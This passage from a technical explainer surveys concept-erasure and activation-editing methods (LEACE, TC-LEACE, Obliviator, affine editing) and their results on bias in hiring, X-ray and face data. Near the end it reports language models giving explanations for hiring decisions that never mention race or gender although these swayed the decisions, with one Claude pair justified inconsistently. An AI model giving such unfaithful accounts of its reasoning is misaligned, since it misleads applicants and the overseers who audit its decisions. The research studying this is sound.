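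where I measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term cannot exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely activations, four for men and four for women. An activation then holds 3 bits of information, of which gender is 1, so at most 2 can survive. An eraser can keep all 2 by pairing each man's activation with a woman's and giving both the same output. The result assumes a finite set of activations, none of which occurs in both groups, and when the groups have differently shaped distributions, a neat pairing may not exist.

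*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method for erasing an attribute using HSIC, a statistic that detects nonlinear dependence and is zero only when two variables are independent. The method, Obliviator, trains a network to reduce the HSIC between the activation and the attribute while keeping the activation dependent on its original version and, if available, on the task label. It then reshapes the result to make the remaining useful information easier to find, and repeats both steps until probes predict the attribute little better than chance.

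MANCE trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation in the direction that weakens the probe's prediction. It allows movement only along directions in which similar, unedited activations vary, and limits the size of each step. These limits are meant to keep the edited activations realistic, so that other information survives. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes differences in how the two groups' activations vary.

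The newest method, from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), is an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the activation into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the code and the person's gender. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between the code and gender, again measured by HSIC. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code only has to carry everything else. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender, the code keeps H(X | A) bits, the theoretical maximum. Training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of gender, which is false for real biographies because men and women differ in profession.

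The next table compares results for BERT on Bias in Bios. The first four rows come from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), which introduces LEOPARD. This method looks for a projection that makes the two groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods. The other rows are approximate values from Simai and colleagues.

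| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder | 56% | 74% |

The autoencoder preserves far more than the others at a similar level of leakage, without using profession labels. Each study trained its own probes, so small differences between their rows mean little. An accuracy of 56% is slightly short of perfect erasure, because always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time in Saillenfest and Lemberger's version of the data.

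Avitan and colleagues compared MANCE++ with Obliviator on the same dataset, but with 13 language models that are not in the table. When they allowed profession accuracy to fall by at most 5 percentage points, MANCE++ brought gender accuracy to within half a point of guessing in 12 models, and Obliviator did so in none. With a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ did so in only three models. These results are probably somewhat optimistic for both methods because, for each model, the researchers reported the round of editing in which the probe's test accuracy came closest to guessing, and they trained the probes on only 7,200 biographies.

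How much profession accuracy is lost also depends on the model. With activations from DeepSeek's 7B model, profession accuracy was still 76.3% when the autoencoder had brought gender accuracy down to about 57%. Akbari and colleagues saw only a mild loss on the same model when Obliviator was given profession labels, and suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned more than a real link between gender and profession. The real link must also contribute, because any classifier that uses only an activation independent of gender has to predict "nurse" equally often for men and women. More women than men are nurses, so some of its predictions must be wrong.

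### Knowledge at the point of the edit

Complete erasure therefore imposes demographic parity on every decision that depends only on the edited activation. It also prevents recognition, because a later step that uses only that activation cannot determine Emily's pronoun.

Erasure prevents a model from using a concept by removing the knowledge, rather than leaving it encoded but unused. A developer could still keep both versions of the activation, sending the erased version to a separate salary predictor and the original to the part of the system that writes the recommendation letter. This is harder inside a single language model, where the same activations may affect both the predicted salary and the pronouns in the letter.

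The autoencoder suggests one way to organise such a system, because it separates gender from everything else. The salary predictor could receive only the code, while the letter writer could receive an activation rebuilt from the code and Emily's gender. Simai and colleagues used the decoder to steer the model by replacing the true attribute with a different one. They did not test whether it could supply gender to one task and withhold it from another.

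## What remains in a representation after erasure

Someone who sees an activation after erasure may still be able to guess the attribute, for two reasons that He and colleagues distinguish in a study of hospitals that share activations instead of patients' X-rays. The first is imputation, which means guessing the attribute from the task label. If most qualified applicants for a senior post are older, an employer who learns that an applicant is qualified can guess that the applicant is older, and no edit to the activations will change that. The second is conditional leakage, which is what the activations reveal about age among applicants with the same label.

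Suppose 80% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones are qualified. An employer who knows only who is qualified can pick out the older applicants with an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8.

He and his colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. An attacker who sees the activations and does better than 0.8 must be getting extra information from them. Doing worse doesn't rule this out, because the attacker's score can rank applicants well within each label but badly across labels.

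### Why an eraser cannot guard both ways

LEACE gives older and younger applicants the same average activation overall. To stop conditional leakage to linear predictors, the averages would also have to match among qualified applicants and among unqualified ones. He et al. prove that the averages cannot match both overall and within each group if the label (here, qualification) is associated with the attribute (age) and a linear task signal remains.

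1. Take any linear score computed from the activation. Suppose the averages match within each label, so that qualified applicants of either age average g₁ and unqualified applicants average g₀.
2. Older applicants then average 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀, and younger applicants average 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀.
3. The difference is 0.6(g₁ − g₀).
4. If the overall averages match too, this difference is zero. Then g₁ = g₀, and the score no longer separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones on average.

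With other shares, the 0.6 becomes the difference between them, so the conflict disappears only if both groups are equally qualified.

Now suppose the score does separate qualified from unqualified applicants, by 10 points in each age group, and the overall averages match. Let u be the average score of unqualified older applicants and v that of unqualified younger ones. Then

u + 0.8 × 10 = v + 0.2 × 10, so u − v = −6.

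Older applicants score 6 points lower than younger applicants with the same qualification. The eraser penalizes the group with more qualified members because it has to cancel the higher average score those members give the group.

A small example shows how LEACE produces the penalty. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, a score (10 if qualified, 0 if not) and an age marker (1 if older, 0 if younger). There are as many older applicants as younger ones.

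| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, qualified | 40% | (10, 1) | (7, 0.5) |
| Older, unqualified | 10% | (0, 1) | (−3, 0.5) |
| Younger, qualified | 10% | (10, 0) | (13, 0.5) |
| Younger, unqualified | 40% | (0, 0) | (3, 0.5) |

Both age groups now average 5 points. A later layer that reads only the first number used to treat equally qualified applicants alike, but after the edit it penalises the older ones. LEACE took the information about age from the marker and mixed it into the score. Without the marker, the only way to equalise the averages would be to give everyone the same score.

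The edit also makes the score worse at ranking applicants. Among pairs of one qualified and one unqualified applicant, 64% have an older qualified applicant and a younger unqualified one, and the average gap between their scores shrinks from 10 points to 4. In the 4% of pairs with the ages reversed, it grows to 16. If scores are normally distributed around their group averages with a standard deviation of 5, the AUROC for qualification falls from 0.92 to 0.79. He and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to estimate in advance how much erasure will reduce performance.

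A developer who wants demographic parity might welcome the penalty, since equal averages are a step towards it. But the edit makes the score depend on age, which is a problem if the developer wants the score to ignore age.

The same conflict arises with more powerful erasers. He et al. prove that when the label and the attribute are related, any informative task score computed from an activation that is independent of the attribute must still depend on the attribute within at least one label. This dependence can also occur when the label and the attribute are unrelated. Suppose half of each age group is qualified, and the activation is 1 if an applicant is either older or qualified but not both, and 0 otherwise. The activation alone reveals nothing about age, but anyone who also knows whether the applicant is qualified can work out the applicant's age group.

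### Erasing within each label

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had already noticed the problem when they introduced INLP in *Null It Out*. They tried to fix it by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

TC-LEACE, the method from He and colleagues, replaces these rounds with a formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺P_cW(x − μ).

This eraser differs from LEACE only in its projection, P_c. In whitened coordinates, P_c projects onto the difference between the averages for older and younger applicants among the qualified, and the same difference among the unqualified. Subtracting these components removes at most two directions, and no smaller linear edit makes the averages for the two age groups equal within both labels. The developer needs both the task label and the attribute to fit the eraser, but neither to apply it.

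In the example, TC-LEACE leaves the score at 10 or 0. It changes each applicant's age marker to the share of applicants with the same label who are older, which is 0.8 for qualified applicants and 0.2 for unqualified ones. Applicants with the same label now have identical activations. Older applicants still average 8 points and younger ones 2, because TC-LEACE keeps any difference that the label accounts for. It therefore treats the label as what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable, and the result is only as fair as the label. If past recruiters called older applicants "qualified" too readily, TC-LEACE would preserve that bias.

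### Chest tubes in hospital X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so about 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. These rates put the imputation ceiling at 0.886.

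The attacker in this experiment knows whether each patient in one group had a tube, and trains a classifier on their activations to infer whether other patients had one. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
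| Same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

A linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but LEACE guarantees that score, so it is not evidence of privacy. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still tell which patients had tubes, with an AUROC of 0.771, so the activations revealed information beyond the diagnosis. A hospital might miss this because the attack without the diagnosis scored 0.804, which was below the ceiling.

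LEACE also greatly weakened the linear classifier for collapsed lungs, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between patients with and without tubes. Before the edit, the classifier separated collapsed lungs from tube-free X-rays without a collapsed lung more easily when the patient with the collapsed lung had a tube (0.949) than when they didn't (0.886). After LEACE, it separated them less easily when that patient had a tube (0.614) than when they didn't (0.808). As with the older applicants, the group with tubes had more positive cases, and the classifier gave those cases lower scores.

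TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the linear loss, raising the AUROC to 0.865, with about the same conditional leakage as LEACE. The gain can't come entirely from the classifier using tubes as a shortcut again, because the classifier also got better at comparisons in which neither patient had a tube, from 0.808 to 0.854. Two other networks showed similar gains, but their conditional leakage was slightly higher with TC-LEACE than with LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023.

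Neither method stopped attackers who used nonlinear classifiers. The nonlinear classifier for collapsed lungs also lost little performance, so LEACE mostly hid information from linear classifiers instead of destroying it. Such an edit gives a hospital little protection if recipients can train any classifier they want.

Some of the leakage to linear attackers comes from sampling error, because TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 X-rays of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung. In a later analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the activations the hospital would release. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.530 among patients with a collapsed lung and 0.564 among the rest after LEACE, but only 0.483 and 0.502 after TC-LEACE. The proof predicts this difference, although the remaining linear leakage is small.

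A cruder edit, which subtracts from each activation whatever a linear model predicts from that patient's attribute, increased the leakage. It raised the nonlinear attacker's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. Kim and colleagues used a similar edit in their study of race and diagnosis. In the hiring example, this edit would subtract 8 points from every older applicant and 2 from every younger one. Qualified applicants who had all scored 10 would then score 2 if older and 8 if younger, so their scores would reveal their age group. LEACE can't add information this way, because it applies the same formula to everyone without using their attribute.

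All of these attacks train a new classifier, as a probe does, so the 0.771 result shows that the activations contain a signal about tubes, but not that any diagnosis relies on it.

An eraser can also seem to preserve task performance because it erased too little. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares its own eraser with several others on a classifier's accuracy for the group where it is least accurate. INLP reached 84.52%, close to the new method's 85.50%, but only while about 46% of the linear leakage remained. The performance of two erasers is therefore comparable only at similar levels of leakage.

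### Eighty-five pairs of facial traits

The chest-tube experiment covers one strongly associated pair. To see how the effects change with the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs labelled with 40 traits. Any trait can be hidden while a network detects another, such as hiding high cheekbones while detecting smiles. They tested 85 pairs with four image networks.

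Conditional leakage was even higher for faces than for X-rays. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the task label recovered the hidden trait with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the network. This attacker kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing. Most of this leakage was nonlinear, since linear attackers without the label reached an AUROC of only 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces.

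Task performance fell much less than in the X-rays, because most of the traits were only weakly related. For linear classifiers, the AUROC for comparisons between people who differed in the hidden trait fell by only 0.011 to 0.014 on average. In the most strongly associated third of trait pairs, it fell by 0.031 to 0.039. He and colleagues predicted these losses from the unedited activations with an average error of about 0.003, so a developer could check whether LEACE is likely to reduce performance much before using it.

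The hypothesis, which was set before the main experiment, was that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss without a detectable increase in conditional leakage. Leakage did not detectably increase, and the loss fell to between 0.0044 and 0.0069, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.039 for the four networks. But the plan included twelve tests, and with that many, some are likely to succeed by luck. After correction for this, the p-values rose to between 0.056 and 0.109, above the limit of 0.05, so the hypothesis failed.

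The failure probably comes more from the choice of pairs than from a flaw in the method. TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the loss for the most strongly associated third of pairs and made almost no difference for the middle third. It did very slightly worse than LEACE for the weakest third, where it removes up to two directions and there is little loss to prevent. But the split into thirds was not a planned test, so the evidence that TC-LEACE helps when the association is strong comes mainly from the X-rays and the proof.

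### Words that still cluster by gender

Researchers found leftover structure of this kind years earlier in word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. One method of removing gender bias deleted the "she"-to-"he" direction from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition. Another trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in the last number of each vector, so that a developer could drop that number.

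Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that both methods left much of the bias in place. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words before the edit, then sorted the edited vectors into two clusters with an algorithm that had no gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy for the first method and 96.53% for the second.

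After erasure, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that such links between stereotyped words matter more than links to pronouns, because a résumé classifier could use the words as proxies for gender.

*Null It Out* was partly a reply to this result. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters hardly matched gender any more. But a small neural network could still separate the words with 85.0% accuracy. A profession's original bias also still correlated with how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had been male-biased, at 0.734, down from 0.852.

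Later methods did not fully solve this either. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaced the 35 rounds of INLP with a single mean projection. This worked about as well, with 81.6% accuracy for the neural network and a neighbour correlation of 0.745. INLP did better on some other tests, but adding random projections to the single step gave similar improvements, so the extra rounds were probably not removing more gender information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) reports a lower neighbour correlation, 0.598, for an eraser that uses the gradients of a trained classifier.

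The later methods look better on the clustering test. With *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), which removes an additional direction before the gender direction, accuracy was 52.3% for the top 500 words and 56.7% for the top 1,000, where 50% is chance, but it was still 71.0% for the top 100. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the test on stereotyped professions and found that several earlier methods did no better than the unedited embeddings. Their scores were only 55% to 58%, though, so there was little clustering left to remove.

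The neighbour test is also hard to interpret, because words with similar meanings should be close together. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of "chemist", which may have male-biased neighbours because it belongs with other scientific words. This is similar to imputation, because a word's meaning is a clue to its stereotype, just as a diagnosis is a clue to whether a patient has a chest tube. A test for conditional leakage would compare words with similar meanings but different gender associations, and none of these measures does that.

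### Later layers that compensate

Word embeddings stay the same after a developer edits them, but a language model's later layers keep computing after an edit and can partly offset it. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), researchers replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output from a different prompt. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport a player was known for. When the researchers replaced a middle layer's output, later layers compensated for about 70% of the resulting drop in the logit of the model's top answer. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

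Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Some of the repair came from rescaling. A transformer divides the final activation by its overall size, so if removing a head shrinks the activation, as it often does, everything left in it is amplified. Rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough guide.

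They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one: the compensating components were already working against the removed signal before anyone removed it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength λ of that signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution was close to a straight line:

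E(λ) = own + γλ.

In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the direction opposed the signal in normal use and opposed it less as the signal weakened. Its effect did not stay flat and then jump, as it would for a component that switched on only after damage. The model's weights alone were also enough to roughly predict the size of γ. The study covers a single task with one-word answers, so it does not rule out other kinds of repair elsewhere.

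None of these experiments erased a protected attribute, and McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether models compensate for lost features in the same way. If they do, the consequences of erasure depend on where the opposing component gets its information. Suppose a gender direction raises men's proposed salaries by $2,000, and a later component reads that direction and subtracts $1,400, leaving a gap of $600. Erasing the direction removes both effects and closes the gap, as the developer intended, although the $600 change understates the direction's $2,000 contribution.

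If the later component instead infers gender from the applicant's hobbies, erasing the direction would leave the component's $1,400 correction in place, and women would be offered $1,400 more than men. Ahmad and colleagues found a second source of this kind. For some directions, "own" differed between true and false statements because those directions also received information by routes that bypassed the main neurons. A developer who finds a reversed gap after an edit should therefore check for a second gender signal before concluding that the edit was too strong.

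## Editing activations while the model decides

LEACE and related methods try to make an attribute unreadable. Some hiring experiments use a simpler edit, which changes activations along one direction while the model reads a résumé.

### Three ways to change a component

Let u be a direction of length one that points from women's activations towards men's. An activation v has the component v·u along it. A developer can change that component in three ways:

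- Steering adds the same vector to every activation: v′ = v + cu.
- Zeroing removes the component: v′ = v − (v·u)u.
- Affine concept editing moves the component to a fixed neutral value b: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose men average 48 along u and women average 14. Steering with c = −17 lowers these averages to 31 and −3, so the gap is still 34. Adding a vector is useful for pushing every answer the same way, for example towards politeness, but it doesn't bring two groups together. Zeroing and affine editing close the gap by giving every applicant the same component along u. Zero may be far from the values the later layers normally receive, but a neutral value of 31, halfway between the groups, is more typical.

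### The affine editing algorithm

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks used affine editing in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They found the race and gender directions with a dataset of short invented decisions, such as hiring and credit decisions, and then applied those directions to real résumés. The algorithm has four steps at each layer.

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each group, giving r₊ for men and r₋ for women (or for White and Black people).
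2. Take the difference r₊ − r₋, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This is u.
3. Set the neutral value halfway between the groups: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation with v′ = v − Σ(v·u_d − b_d)u_d, where the sum covers d = race and d = gender.

The edit acts on every token at every layer. As an example with gender only, suppose men's activations average (30, 40), women's average (10, 10), and the standard deviations are 20 and 40. The difference between the averages is (20, 30). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 0.75), and scaling to unit length gives u = (0.8, 0.6). The groups average 48 and 14 along u, so b is the midpoint, 31. An applicant with the activation (25, 35) has a component of 41 along u, which is 10 above b. Subtracting 10u gives (17, 29). Zeroing would subtract 41u and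 give (−7.8, 10.4), which is much further from the original activation.

Because of the division in step 2, men and women still have different averages after the edit, (16.4, 29.8) and (23.6, 20.2), so a linear probe could still tell them apart. LEACE avoids this by converting the component back to the original scale before subtracting it. Affine editing as Karvonen and Marks define it makes the averages equal only if u points exactly along their original difference, so it does not guarantee linear guardedness.

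### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. They told the models to act as screening agents and decide whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles.

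With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the average racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added the name of Meta, General Motors or Palantir, a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and sometimes a location. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared.

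Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's description. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted all diversity language from Meta's description.

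Editing requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on the open models. The table gives the interview rate for Black applicants minus the rate for White applicants, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Meta, no edit | Meta, edited | Colleges, no edit | Colleges, edited | General Motors, top 10%, no edit | General Motors, top 10%, edited |
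|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | 5.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

The résumés in the college test had no names but listed membership in an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The edit also reduced the gaps in this test, even though its race direction came from data unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and represented it much as they represented race inferred from a name. College choice also signals prestige and region, but editing a race direction would be less likely to remove those effects.

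Across all the tests, the average gaps after editing were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Some individual prompts had larger gaps. With Meta's description and one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men. With another instruction, it accepted men 3.2 points more often. These gaps partly cancel in the average, but an employer would use only one prompt and so would get that prompt's full gap.

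### What the edit cost

Karvonen and Marks measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The edit lowered the score by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, zeroing the same directions worked for Mistral and Gemma-2, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. The researchers suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations caused this. That would fit the numerical example, in which zeroing moves an applicant's activations about four times as far as affine editing.

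The edit also changed how many people got an interview. With simple prompts, overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, but with Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this can explain only part of the increase, because the model became more lenient towards both groups. The rate rose from 48% to 67% for White applicants and from 59% to 67% for Black applicants, who already had the advantage. In Mistral, the rate for White applicants barely changed, while the rate for Black applicants fell from 46% to 33%.

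None of these measurements shows whether an edited model still prefers the better-qualified applicants. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so it would be hard to judge who was best qualified. In the comments on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a blog post about the study, its author says the team did not compare the edit with fine-tuning, which might also have reduced the bias.

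### Explanations that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks checked whether some of the biased models mentioned race or gender when explaining their decisions. According to the blog post, they examined over 1,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned either as a factor.

A closer analysis covered 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In one pair with the same military IT career, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker. It described the skills from that career as transferable when explaining her acceptance, but treated the same background as a reason for doubt when explaining his rejection.

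*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found the same pattern more widely by automatically searching for concepts that changed a model's decision but did not appear in its stated reasons. Across seven models and decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, it found such effects for race, gender, religion and ethnicity. It also found some that earlier work had missed, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

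An explanation that doesn't mention an attribute is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores it. It is also poor evidence about whether the model recognised the attribute, because all the models may have recognised that Tamika Williams was probably a Black woman without writing it down. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found signs that features related to race and gender were active in late layers even when the explanation mentioned neither. They warn that they studied few models and could have picked out patterns by chance.

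### Whether the edited model still knows

In their introduction, Karvonen and Marks present internal edits as a way to remove a model's ability to represent demographic attributes. In their discussion, they say that the edits neutralise the attributes' influence on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts. Their experiments are consistent with both descriptions, because they never asked an edited model to identify an applicant's race or gender. MMLU scores don't show whether the concepts remain, since a model could answer questions about physics or law without being able to tell that Emily is a woman's name.

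Either result is plausible. The edit covers every token and layer, so later layers cannot retrieve an unedited copy of the name. But it removes only one direction per attribute, and the scaling in step 2 can leave a linear signal behind.

An experiment on gender suggests that a strong edit of this kind can destroy recognition. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) asked eight models to name the gender in a sentence. About half of the sentences used neutral words instead of explicit ones like "she", and much of the rest stated the gender outright. The bias score was the typical difference between the probabilities of female and male answers. Zeroing the gender component at one layer lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral NeMo 12B and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

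Cyberey and colleagues count this as less bias. But when a sentence says "she", "female" is the correct answer, so a score near zero means Mistral NeMo could no longer name even a stated gender. Affine editing may do less damage than zeroing, but it also gives men and women the same component along the gender direction. The Karvonen and Marks study is therefore good evidence that an edit can stop race and gender from affecting interviews, but not that the model keeps its knowledge while the edit is on.

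### A race edit that depended on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan had less success with two smaller models. In Gemma 2B, they edited only the final token's activation at one layer, within the 500-dimensional race subspace they had trained to reproduce the effect of changing a name. Their main edit replaced each applicant's position in that subspace with the average over all races, which extends the neutral midpoint to more than two groups.

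They measured bias by giving the same qualifications to Asian, Black, Latino and White applicants and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average over all applicants, multiplied by 100, gives a score from 0 to 50. The first two rows of the table use subspaces trained for the same task, and the other three use the subspace trained on university admissions.

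| Test | Bias score, no edit | Bias score, edited | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Hiring, admissions subspace | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 |

The edit removed 57% of the bias in admissions and 38% in hiring, and it transferred well from admissions to hiring. The apparent success with bulleted lists is misleading because acceptance fell from 41% to 4%, and a model that rejects nearly everyone gets a low bias score. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation worked almost as well as averaging the race subspace (5.05), so there is little evidence that the subspace captured race in that format. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edit removed 32% of the bias in admissions but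 failed in hiring.

Zeroing the subspace reduced the admissions score further, to 2.60. But in hiring, it made Gemma reject everyone. Removing 500 random dimensions did the same, so the failure may have had nothing to do with race.

Karvonen and Marks chose their synthetic data partly to test whether their directions would generalise better, and the directions did. This could have been because they used larger models, removed one direction per attribute instead of 500 dimensions, or edited every token and layer, but no experiment has varied these choices one at a time. The biases also differed, with Gemma 2B favouring White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones.

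### Steering a model that reads tables

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) steered TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data rather than text. Their framework, MICF, adds a steering vector to the model's activations. They tested it on predicting urinary tract infections in young children and on predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.

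To find the vector, they compared the activations for a record with those for the same record after changing its race. They either changed only the race entry or also had a language model adjust any features it predicted race would influence. Using both methods on two datasets gave four vectors, and they tested each one on both datasets.

The effect of race on the predicted probability fell in seven of the eight tests. It fell by 8.9 to 15.4 points with vectors from simple race changes and by 1.8 to 8.8 points with the others. Accuracy tended to drop more when the reduction was larger, by up to 5.5 points. In the eighth test, a vector from simple race changes in the reoffending data increased the effect of race by 16.5 points when tested on the same data.

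These reductions are hard to interpret because steering adds the same vector to both versions of a record. The difference between their activations stays the same, so the effect of race can fall only if the later computation responds less to that difference. Suppose changing race raises a prediction from 50% to 73%, an increase of 1 in log-odds. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds of both versions, the predictions become 95% and 98%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 3, but the model has become less sensitive to every feature, not only race. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help show how much of the reduction came from this general loss of sensitivity.

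Anderson and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly through the direct effect of race rather than through correlated features. Their formulas don't support this conclusion, because they use the output of layer 10 as the mediator, not a correlated feature in the table.

### When an edit fails

A simple model helps to explain these mixed results. Suppose the layers after an affine edit act like a linear score w·v, and changing the applicant's name changes the activation by δ. The name then changes the score by w·δ before the edit and by

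w·δ − (w·u)(u·δ)

after it. This is zero if δ points exactly along u, or if the later layers ignore the part of δ that doesn't.

If u is slightly wrong, some bias remains. When w and δ point the same way and u is at an angle θ to them, the remaining share is sin²θ, so an error of 30 degrees leaves a quarter of the bias and an error of 45 degrees leaves half.

A cue the developer did not consider can produce a different δ. The college test suggests that colleges and names changed the activations in similar ways in the larger models, but hobbies or writing style may change them differently.

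The direction may also overlap with something the decision needs. If experienced applicants have a higher component along u, the edit removes part of the benefit of experience, even between two applicants of the same race and gender. The race and gender directions can also overlap. Suppose their dot product is 0.2 and an applicant's gender component is 10 above neutral. Step 4 subtracts both corrections at once, which leaves the race component 2 below neutral, so the applicant's gender can affect the score through the race direction.

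Even with the right direction, the neutral value b may be wrong for a new prompt. If applicants in that prompt average 40 along u but b is still 31, the edit moves the average applicant by −9u. The gap closes, but everyone's score shifts by −9(w·u), which might explain why Gemma-3 12B became more lenient towards all applicants.

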